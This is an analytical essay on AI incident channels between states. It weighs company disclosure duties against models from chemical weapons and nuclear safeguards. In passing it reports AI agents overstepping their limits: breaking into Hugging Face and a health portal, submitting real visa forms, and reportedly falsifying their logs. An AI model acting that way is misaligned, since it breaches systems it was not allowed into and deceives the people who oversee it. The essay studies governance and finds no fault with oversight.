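# Can governments commit private AI developers to transparency towards other states?

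## Why a government's word about AI depends on private companies

Private companies build and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments have begun to make promises to one another about them. In September 2026, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet calls these "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the US executive branch's official term for AI, and does not mean a system cleverer than people. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used the word AI when it announced the agreement in *Urgent* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the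 Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure. One state shows another what it is doing, or warns it in time, so that the other has less reason to fear it. The measure need not limit anything, and neither country gives up a model or a data centre by joining the channel. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times column published shortly before the summit, described the aim as visibility rather than trust. Each side should see enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness, the column argued.

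In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of a Project Syndicate article, Lee and Hedlin argue that before either government sends anything across the Pacific, it has a more urgent problem at home: the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information that an AI safety channel would need.

### Missiles and models

People who discuss the channel often compare it with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the American and Russian centres as open around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side notifies the other at least 24 hours before launching a strategic ballistic missile and gives the launch and impact areas. The officer who drafts the notice can get every fact in it from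 the armed forces, because the state owns the missile, picks the date and employs the crew. If the notice is false, the state itself has lied or made a mistake.

Suppose the incident involves an AI agent instead of a missile. An American company is testing the agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, when it gets out of its test environment and into the network of a Chinese port. Technicians at the port see an intrusion from American addresses, and Beijing uses the channel to ask what is going on. The official in Washington who takes the call may know nothing about it. To answer, probably within hours, the official has to find out from the company which model was running, what instructions it had, what it did and whether anyone has stopped it. Whatever Washington then tells Beijing is the company's account.

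The port is invented, but the rest is close to what happened in 2026. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, covers both cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a smaller case at Anthropic, another leading American developer. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but it could not load the copy, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

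Self-reporting of this sort is common. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms themselves and the companies that rogue agents had breached. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in some jurisdictions' existing reporting laws.

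Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments play a major role in developing AI, and examine how Washington and Beijing could check on each other. They point out that many of their methods would also work on companies. But a government that relies on private developers first has to obtain records that it would already have if it ran the AI project itself.

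### What the companies hold

Five kinds of information matter most to a state that wants reassurance.

- Weights are the numbers that training sets and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so no company will send them abroad. What a foreign state could reasonably want is evidence that the model someone tested is the same one the company is running.
- Training records cover the data, the code and the methods behind a model. They show how the company made it, and would show a competitor how to make another.
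- Test results include measurements of dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, and of how the model behaves when people try to get round its safeguards.
- Incident logs record what a model did, step by step, and what staff did in response.
- Compute use means how many AI chips the company ran, for how long and on what work. It is the nearest equivalent to a missile count.

How much safety test information reaches the public depends on the company and the country. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found a published safety result for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure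 for American developers, several of which publish safety reports for some of their major launches, so the count does not show which country's developers publish more.

Even with full access, a government would have two different jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale compute from searching for undeclared ones. Both are needed because a company can report accurately on one data centre and leave out another.

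### Why they resist disclosure

Trade secrecy is the reason for withholding information that companies can most easily put in legal terms. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If a rival learns it, a court cannot make the rival forget it. A company that gives its training methods to one official also cannot control how many other people see them.

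Competition also makes companies wary of going first, even where no secret is at stake. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Anthropic in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That commitment concerned restraint, but much the same reasoning applies to disclosure, because a company that reports every failure looks less safe than a rival that reports none. Governments can use this argument too, since a company that fears being the only one to disclose has less to fear from a duty that applies to all its rivals as well.

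Liability also discourages disclosure, because an honest incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The suit gives lawyers for any developer a reason to keep written accounts of failed tests short.

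The security objection bears most directly on sharing information with another state. On 8 September three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by harvesting their output, a technique known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An American company could fairly ask why its government should pass technical details to the state where those firms operate. Caroline Zier, who leads national security initiatives at OpenAI, told a conference in November that anyone entering such talks should pay attention to what they can expect in return for what they share, according to a second-hand account in Broadband Breakfast. Chinese developers have reason for a similar worry, since Washington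 has invoked national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

Companies do sometimes report to governments. Anthropic went to the government about the visa forms, and OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But without a duty to report, a company chooses what to disclose, when, and in how much detail, and a foreign government cannot tell a full account from a partial one.

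### What international law asks of the state

Treaties bind the states that join them, but a company ordinarily has no obligations under a treaty until its own country's law imposes them. A state that lacks such a law is still bound, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform one. The only exception, in Article 46, covers a state whose consent to the treaty plainly broke a fundamental rule of its own law on who may conclude treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without ratification.

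A government that has promised by treaty to report AI incidents cannot excuse a missed report by saying that its legislature never gave it the power to ask developers for the information. In 2004, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell a group of Mexican prisoners on death row about their right to consular help, and that American courts had to review their cases. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this judgment was not enforceable in domestic law because Congress had passed no statute to give it effect. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. The United States was still bound by its international duty, and was in breach of it.

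International law treats Texas as part of the United States, but it does not treat a private company that way. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001, in articles that are not a treaty but that courts cite widely. Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons counts as the state's own if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets "control" strictly, so money or general support from a government is not enough. Under Article 11, conduct also becomes the state's own to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it, as Iran did after students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

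A company does not act for its government merely by paying taxes and holding permits, so these ties alone do not make an OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal a US government operation. The state can still be responsible for failing to prevent harm from its territory, though governments disagree about how far this duty extends in cyberspace.

This rule offers limited reassurance in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government's statement that a company acted without its orders may be true and may settle the legal question, but the other government needs a reason to believe it, and the best evidence is in the company's logs.

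When a ministry sends another state a declaration (a formal statement of facts), its own state is responsible for what the declaration says, including any errors that came from a company. Whether such an error also breaches the treaty depends on the treaty's wording. A government that knows little about AI can still keep a promise to pass on whatever its companies report, but a promise that the reports are true is far harder to keep.

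A treaty about AI companies usually needs domestic legislation. In Britain, a treaty puts no duties on private people or companies until Parliament legislates. In the United States, some treaties take effect directly as law, but a rule that makes companies hand over records, with penalties for refusing, normally takes an act of Congress. International bodies do not remove this need. Sofi notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with 193 member states and a legal inspection system, cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to disclose its model evaluations or internal tests.

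The two governments announced the September channel in a fact sheet and a ministry statement, which look like political promises rather than a treaty. Article 27 does not apply to such promises, and breaking one damages only a government's reputation. In 2015 the same two countries pledged not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The pledge also covered only what governments did or knowingly supported.

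### Five questions

How far other states can rely on a government's word about a company depends on five factors. The same factors apply to a chemical plant, a reactor, a satellite operator or a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability).

1. What obliges the company? It may be a statute, a condition in a licence, a clause in a contract, or nothing beyond the company's own choice. Official language can blur the difference. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that reporting incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary, but the account in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which reached it through two other outlets, gives no means of monitoring compliance and no sanction. Days later three federal agencies published incident practices that companies may follow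 or ignore. Lee and Hedlin find no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

2. What information does the duty cover? Much turns on the threshold. California has a reporting law, and its officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet it. On the US–China channel, the experts who spoke to VOA had different triggers in mind: Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If a government promises another state more than its own law makes companies report, it will miss events that it has undertaken to announce.

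3. What may the government pass on, and under what protection? A company may be willing to tell its own regulator something that it would never want a rival power to read. Most governments must also protect confidential business information, a legal category wider than trade secrets, once they hold it. A short notice that an incident has happened and is over gives away much less than the logs behind it, and also proves much less. Triolo thinks that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

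4. Can the government check the claim before vouching for it? That takes legal access, people who understand the systems, and enough computing power to repeat a test. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal testing body at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at almost $90 million. In China, they write, the state has broad authority over technology companies, but several agencies share the oversight, and many of the best technical people work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. Logs need checking too: the agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly falsified theirs. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify such claims with monitoring devices on or near AI chips, though much of that technology does not exist yet. Interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers would be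 ready sooner.

5. What happens if the company refuses, or is wrong? A fine may be trivial to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the loss of a licence may not be. Honest mistakes need different treatment from concealment, because a company that expects punishment for correcting its own report will be slow to correct it. The government has a problem of its own here. It has already told another state something untrue, and unless the company must report its corrections as well, it may go on repeating it.

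## Chemical companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges governments to report on private companies to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body in The Hague that runs the treaty, and to let OPCW inspectors into the companies' plants. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and came into force on 29 April 1997. Earlier arms control treaties had mostly limited the weapons that states deployed and had seldom applied to private factories, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for two congressional committees.

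The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover private industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, becomes mustard agent in a single step. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can hardly tell whether a plant is making ink or mustard agent, so verification requires companies to provide information and allow inspectors on site.

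### How the industry came to support inspections

During the First World War part of the American chemical industry made poison gas, and afterwards it lobbied against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War changed manufacturers' minds about military work. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading US trade body, began to support a worldwide ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing one would look terrible. The association also wanted to help write the treaty rather than be handed a finished one.

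In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where diplomats talked with representatives of some 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum that grew out of the meeting advised the treaty's negotiators in Geneva. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the forum with several provisions that limit how far inspectors may go and protect company secrets. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American association's working group on the subject, said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would be technically sound.

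In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for wider inspections than the governments had planned. The draft treaty concentrated on plants making a fairly small set of dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. If foreigners were going to inspect their plants, the companies wanted their rivals' plants inspected too. They proposed that every plant in the world that could make a chemical weapon or its ingredients be open to random inspection. Each plant would have a low chance of a visit, the burden would fall on more countries, and a cheating state would find it harder to hide production in an ordinary factory. In exchange the companies wanted inspection procedures that protected their legitimate business interests.

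The negotiators widened the system, but by less than the companies had asked for. The US government had liked the idea at first, but then worried about secret military sites that stored the same chemicals. Some developing countries feared for their young chemical industries.

Governments also tested the rules before agreeing to them. From the late 1980s, several ran trial inspections at chemical plants and military sites in their own countries. The British trials helped to shape managed access, the practice of letting inspectors in under agreed limits. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment recommended mock inspections at commercial plants so that companies could work out beforehand which equipment to cover. The Commerce Department also tested its draft forms in the field and revised them after companies commented.

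### What a plant has to declare

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much ordinary commerce depends on them. A fourth group takes in organic chemicals that are on no list, because a plant that makes them in bulk may also be able to make a weapon. These are the yearly amounts that matter for an American plant:

| Group | Examples | Plant declares above | Routine inspection possible |
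|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agents, ricin | 100 grams in total | At any declared plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol; the hallucinogen BZ | 1 tonne for most; 100 kg or 1 kg for three more dangerous entries | Above ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

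For Schedule 2 chemicals, the duty applies to plants that process or consume them as well as plants that produce them. A car or electronics manufacturer may therefore have to file forms even if it doesn't consider itself a chemical company. Some kinds of production are exempt, including oil refining, most plastics, and chemicals made by biological processes, such as those in beer and wine.

The plant sends its forms to the Commerce Department, which checks them, adds up national totals, and passes the results to the State Department. State is the US national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW on the country's behalf, and it sends the declarations to The Hague. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002, set out this route in its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which based the companies' duties on an act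 of Congress, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

Each step takes time. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the OPCW requires figures for the past year within 90 days of its end, and forecasts 60 or 90 days before the new year begins, depending on the chemical's schedule. When the American system began, the Commerce Department asked companies for their forecasts about two months before the OPCW's deadlines.

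Suppose a plant made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2025 and used 800 kilograms of it on the same site to make ink. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* sets a one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol, which applies to each activity separately. The plant therefore declares 12,000 kilograms of production, to the nearest 10 kilograms, but declares its consumption only if that exceeded a tonne in either of the two previous years. If the plant exported more than a tonne, it also declares the amount sent to each destination, and every destination must be a member of the convention.

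The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, or ten tonnes for this chemical, so the OPCW may send a team. It must give 48 hours' notice, may stay for up to four days, and may make at most two routine visits a year. A plant that made six tonnes would file the same forms but would not be subject to routine inspection. A plant that made 800 kilograms and used 300 would file nothing, because the declaration threshold applies to production and use separately.

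The rule also looks back over three calendar years. If the 12-tonne plant stopped production at the end of 2025, it would still file declarations of zero production for 2026 and 2027 and stay open to inspection. Without the look-back, a plant could make a large batch one year and avoid declaration and inspection the next.

BIS counts the thiodiglycol in a mixture only if it makes up 30 percent or more of the mixture. A plant that makes 800 kilograms of the pure chemical and another 300 kilograms in a 32 percent mixture has made 1,100 kilograms and must declare it. If the mixture were 25 percent thiodiglycol, the 300 kilograms would not count, and the plant would not have to declare its production.

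### Three years without American declarations

The US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, and the United States ratified it the next day. The first US industry declarations were due by July, but the government had none to submit because no law yet required companies to provide the information.

The Senate unanimously passed an implementing bill that May, but the House of Representatives took until October 1998, when it put the Senate's text unchanged into a large spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). President Clinton signed the bill that month. In June 1999 he issued the executive order that named the State Department as national authority and directed agencies to write rules. Commerce published a draft in July, received comments from 18 respondents, and issued the final text on 30 December. Companies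 then had until 30 March 2000 to file. On 8 May Commerce announced that the first industry data had gone to The Hague and that inspections would start that month, according to BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000).

The OPCW had scheduled inspections of American plants for 1999, and when the delay prevented these, it moved some of them to other countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reported that member states resented this because their own industries were receiving more inspectors than American companies were. By May 2000 the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections outside the United States, some of them at foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

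The friction continued after the rules came out. The Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff for the number of inspections the OPCW wanted. It would host one team at a time and leave at least a week between visits to protect company secrets. In 1997 it had told Congress to expect about 40 routine inspections a year, but for 2000, with inspections starting in May, it expected 18.

Companies had little to do with the delay. The Arms Control Association blamed wrangling between US agencies, and the main trade association had backed the treaty for two decades. For those three years the United States was in the position Article 27 of the Vienna Convention describes, bound to do something it had no means of doing under its own law.

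Other members found different ways to compel their companies to provide information. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares their laws. New Zealand let a senior official demand information by written notice. Sweden collected much of what it needed through an existing law on hazardous chemicals. Japan required permits, and permit holders had to keep a diary of their chemicals in a set form. Tanzman and Kellman thought permits could be burdensome but made it easier to find the companies and get uniform records from them.

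They also warned that a reporting duty without penalties is "merely hortatory". Under Swiss law, a deliberate failure could bring prison or a fine of up to a million francs, and a negligent one a fine of up to 100,000. The American rules include penalties for breaking the reporting and inspection duties, and they let a company amend its declaration when it finds a mistake, so that the government can correct what it has told The Hague.

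### Company data in foreign hands

Competitors can use the production volumes in a declaration to see how busy a plant is, and the forecasts to see where the business is heading. Industry also feared what inspectors might notice on site, since the teams would include people from rival economies and unfriendly states. In its 1993 study, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspections might add only marginally to the risk of industrial espionage, because spies had so many other ways to get information, and that good preparation could manage the remaining risk.

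In the United States, Part 718 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations protects companies' confidential business information. According to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, this includes prices, research, plant designs, chemical structures and any figure that identifies the type or quantity of a chemical a plant uses or makes.

A table then shows which fields on each form count as confidential without the company having to ask. These include every field on the forms for Schedule 2 quantities, exports and forecasts, but none on the form for unscheduled organic chemicals. Commerce had earlier described that form as requiring only the plant's location and a broad range of output. A company that wants anything else protected has to say so in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would harm its ability to compete.

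The 1998 Act expressly provides for the US government to give confidential business information to the OPCW's staff and to other member states, in line with the convention's confidentiality rules. An American official who forwards a company's production figures therefore does not have to work out whether trade secrets law forbids it.

The OPCW has three grades for sensitive material: "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected". US policy is to mark all plant information in declarations "protected", and to use one of the top two grades for secrets that inspectors learn on site. The OPCW may pass some declared information to another member state that asks for it, which must store it and restrict access to it according to its grade. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential during their employment and for five years afterwards.

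Other parts of the US government can also obtain the data. The Act exempts confidential business information from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. But the government must give the data to a congressional committee whose chairman or senior minority member asks in writing, and to other federal agencies for the enforcement of "any other law". In principle, the figures a company reports for the treaty could be used in an environmental case against it. The law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro saw a similar risk in inspections, and in 1997 it advised clients not to let the environmental or workplace safety agencies join an OPCW visit, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*.

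The Congressional Research Service found that there had been no prosecutions for unlawful disclosure by late 2003. That is mildly reassuring, though inspectors had been visiting American plants for only three and a half years, and a company may never find out how a rival obtained its confidential information.

### The price of American consent

Before the Senate voted on the convention, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration testified to Congress in 1997 about how it would protect industry. It would permit no "fishing expeditions", screen the list of inspectors and reject any it found unsuitable, and help companies prepare for site-by-site agreements on how an inspection would run. The Senate then attached 28 conditions to its approval, and the 1998 Act added further safeguards. Some of these protect companies and some protect the government.

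The warrant rules deal with the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of wrongdoing as long as the inspection follows a neutral plan. A member state that suspects a breach can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, and a foreign government's suspicion may not be enough to persuade an American judge to grant one.

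The Act also lets companies claim compensation from the US government if OPCW employees cause them to lose trade secrets. A Senate condition forbids inspectors from sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. Another section of the Act exempts companies from reporting unlisted organic chemicals that arise as by-products or waste, mainly for the benefit of paper manufacturers. Section 237 lets the president refuse an inspection that "may cause a threat to U.S. national security interests".

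Supporters of the convention criticized several of these terms, according to the Congressional Research Service. The convention has no provision that lets a state refuse an inspection, so a president who used section 237 could put the United States in breach. Even if no president ever used it, other governments could copy the clause. The ban on exporting samples weakens confidence in the results because every American sample has to be tested in the United States. Critics also thought that the compensation section required too little proof from claimants, and that the exemption for by-products would rule out a useful, unintrusive way of taking samples.

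The argument for these terms is that they protect national security and commercial secrets, and that some of them were needed for the treaty to work in the United States at all. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that unless Congress settled the constitutional questions, companies might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out, and the delays could seriously embarrass the government. This is a good argument for the terms on warrants, because the convention itself lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access for a challenge inspection, and most companies were likely to consent to inspections anyway.

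Section 237 is hard to defend as a protection for company secrets, because the president's test for refusing an inspection is national security. No constitutional rule required the section either. A refusal would be lawful under US law but would breach the Convention. The ban on sending samples abroad is easier to defend, because a company has good reason to fear what a foreign laboratory might learn from its product. However, a foreign government also has reason to question a test that it cannot repeat at home.

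### What inspectors can check

The OPCW can inspect a plant to check the figures that the State Department forwards, so the department does not have to vouch for them alone. A Commerce official leads the American host team that escorts the inspectors. The inspectors try to confirm that the declaration is accurate, that the work is commercial, that nobody has diverted scheduled chemicals, and that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. The host team may cover up or remove anything confidential that is irrelevant to these questions.

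Even the number of inspections planned for 2027 would leave most declared chemical plants uninspected that year. In its 2025 *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the return to 241 industry inspections worldwide in 2027, which members had agreed in the OPCW's budget. The word "return" implies that the number had fallen below 241. In the United States alone, the Commerce Department in 2000 put the number of sites open to inspection at 84 that handled the most sensitive chemicals and about 475 that made less sensitive organic ones.

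In the first three months of 2027, until the United States sends its figures for 2026, the OPCW may choose American plants to inspect based on earlier declarations. BIS therefore lets operators report on a special form, by 14 December 2026, that a plant's output of unscheduled chemicals has dropped below the inspection threshold.

The inspection system is much better at checking what a company has declared than at finding what it has left out. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2003 that the convention's supporters and opponents mostly agreed the OPCW would not detect every secret programme. Challenge inspections are meant to uncover such programmes, but the United States did not ask for one even when it accused Iran and Sudan of breaking the treaty. American diplomats argued that inspectors would probably find nothing and might clear a guilty state by mistake.

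### Weighing chemicals and measuring models

Much of this could carry over to AI companies: a statute that compels reports, one office that collects them, confidentiality markings that the receiving states have agreed to respect, and express permission to send the data abroad. The thresholds are harder to carry over, because a plant manager can work out the company's duty by weighing its chemicals and checking the schedules. If the thiodiglycol comes to 1,100 kilograms, the company declares it, and an inspector from any country can weigh it again and get the same answer.

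The danger of an AI model has no such unit. Governments can count the computing power used in training, but two models that used the same amount may differ widely in what they can do, and a developer can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also harder than testing a sample for sarin. If a model helps a tester break into a network, it has the ability, but if it fails, the tester may have asked in the wrong way.

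The convention bans any toxic chemical that has no legitimate use in the amounts produced, whether or not it is listed, but its reporting duties depend on lists and thresholds, which leave gaps. A classified US report that leaked in 1997 supposedly described a new Russian agent that modified pesticide plants could make from chemicals outside the convention's controls. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would go out of date sooner than a list of chemicals, because AI capabilities change faster than the chemistry of nerve agents.

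Some questions about AI also need faster answers than the Convention's reporting provides. A plant that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in January has until the next year to report it, which is soon enough for a treaty about stockpiles. But an official asking whether an American AI agent is loose in a Chinese port needs an answer the same day.

Transparency commitments should be easier to apply to AI in one respect, because there are few frontier developers and every government knows who they are. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered thousands of firms, many of them small and unaware of the treaty. In early 1993, a US agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties, and 110 attended.

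The two industries also have different things to protect. American chemical companies had already left the weapons business when they began to support the ban, and their declarations helped show that they had stayed out of it. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, would be reporting on the abilities of the product it sells.

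## Private nuclear plants under international inspection

Nuclear fuel companies, unlike AI developers, handle a dangerous material that an inspector can weigh. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the system of records, reports and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use in these countries, including material in private plants.

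The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, so each government has to get the figures on nuclear material from its companies. Most of these agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* (INFCIRC/153), which requires a state to maintain "a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material" that safeguards cover. Several countries can share one of these systems, known as a state system of accounting and control (SSAC).

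### From the factory floor to Vienna

When a private company builds a factory to turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel, it describes the plant to its regulator before any uranium arrives, and the government passes the description to the IAEA. The description covers where material enters, how it moves and where staff can measure it. The IAEA uses it to divide the site into material balance areas, which are zones such as a whole building or a single storeroom. Staff can measure all the nuclear material that crosses each area's boundary and count all the material inside.

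The company does most of the daily work of accounting for nuclear material. When a cylinder of uranium comes in, staff weigh it and measure the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on. They record the results and any difference from the sender's figures. They also record shipments, waste and accidental losses, and they count all the material on site, usually once a year. The company must keep the records for at least five years.

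Next, the company reports to the national or regional authority, which checks the figures and sends them to the IAEA. Reports of stock changes are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes happened, and the results of a full count within 30 days of the count. If a government thinks more than an agreed amount may have gone missing, it must send a special report without delay. It can also correct earlier reports, but each correction must identify the entry it changes.

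IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with the company's books, and the books with the uranium. They can make their own measurements, take duplicate samples, and put seals and cameras on containers. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at most others, but can make some routine visits without notice. The government may turn down individual inspectors and may send its own officials along, provided they don't slow the inspectors down.

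The template also limits how much inspection a company must accept. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine visits a year. For a plutonium plant, the annual limit in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of the kilograms of plutonium it holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. A plant that handles eight tonnes a year could therefore receive about 2,700 inspector-days annually, equivalent to nine inspectors working full time.

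Some of these methods began as commercial practice. In 1969 the IAEA made its first inspection of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A private company, Nuclear Fuel Services, ran the plant at West Valley in New York State. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the electricity companies that sent fuel there hired agents to watch the measurements and sometimes analyse samples independently, because payment depended on how much material the plant recovered. The IAEA's inspectors copied much of this. The customers' checks also made the government's job easier.

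### What the sums can prove

The calculation at the centre of safeguards is short:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a private company, owns a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan. According to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, the plant began 2007 with 737 kilograms of separated plutonium, separated another 1,880 during tests that year, shipped none and ended the year with 2,612.

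737 + 1,880 − 0 − 2,612 = 5 kilograms

Radioactive decay and waste explained part of the five kilograms. The remainder, less than three kilograms, was material unaccounted for.

To judge a gap like this, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against treating these figures as the minimum for a bomb.

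Three kilograms is well under the eight that make up a significant quantity, but every figure in the calculation has some measurement error. An error of 1 percent on the 1,880 kilograms would be about 19 kilograms, more than two significant quantities. The real error was probably smaller, since purified plutonium is easier to measure than dissolved fuel. Still, a result near zero might mean that nothing was missing, or that a theft and a measurement error had cancelled out.

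At full capacity the problem is much bigger. The Rokkasho plant's design output is eight tons of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how much could disappear from such a plant before the books would reliably show it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out the formula:

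Smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × measurement error × material handled between counts

The 3.29 is twice 1.645. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the gap is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, an honest plant will set it off by chance 5 percent of the time. To set it off 95 percent of the time, a real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. With an error of 1 percent and about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, that loss is 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

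Counting more often helps because less material passes through between counts. But with monthly counts, the same formula still gives about 20 kilograms, or two and a half significant quantities. A plant that stopped every month to count its plutonium would also produce little.

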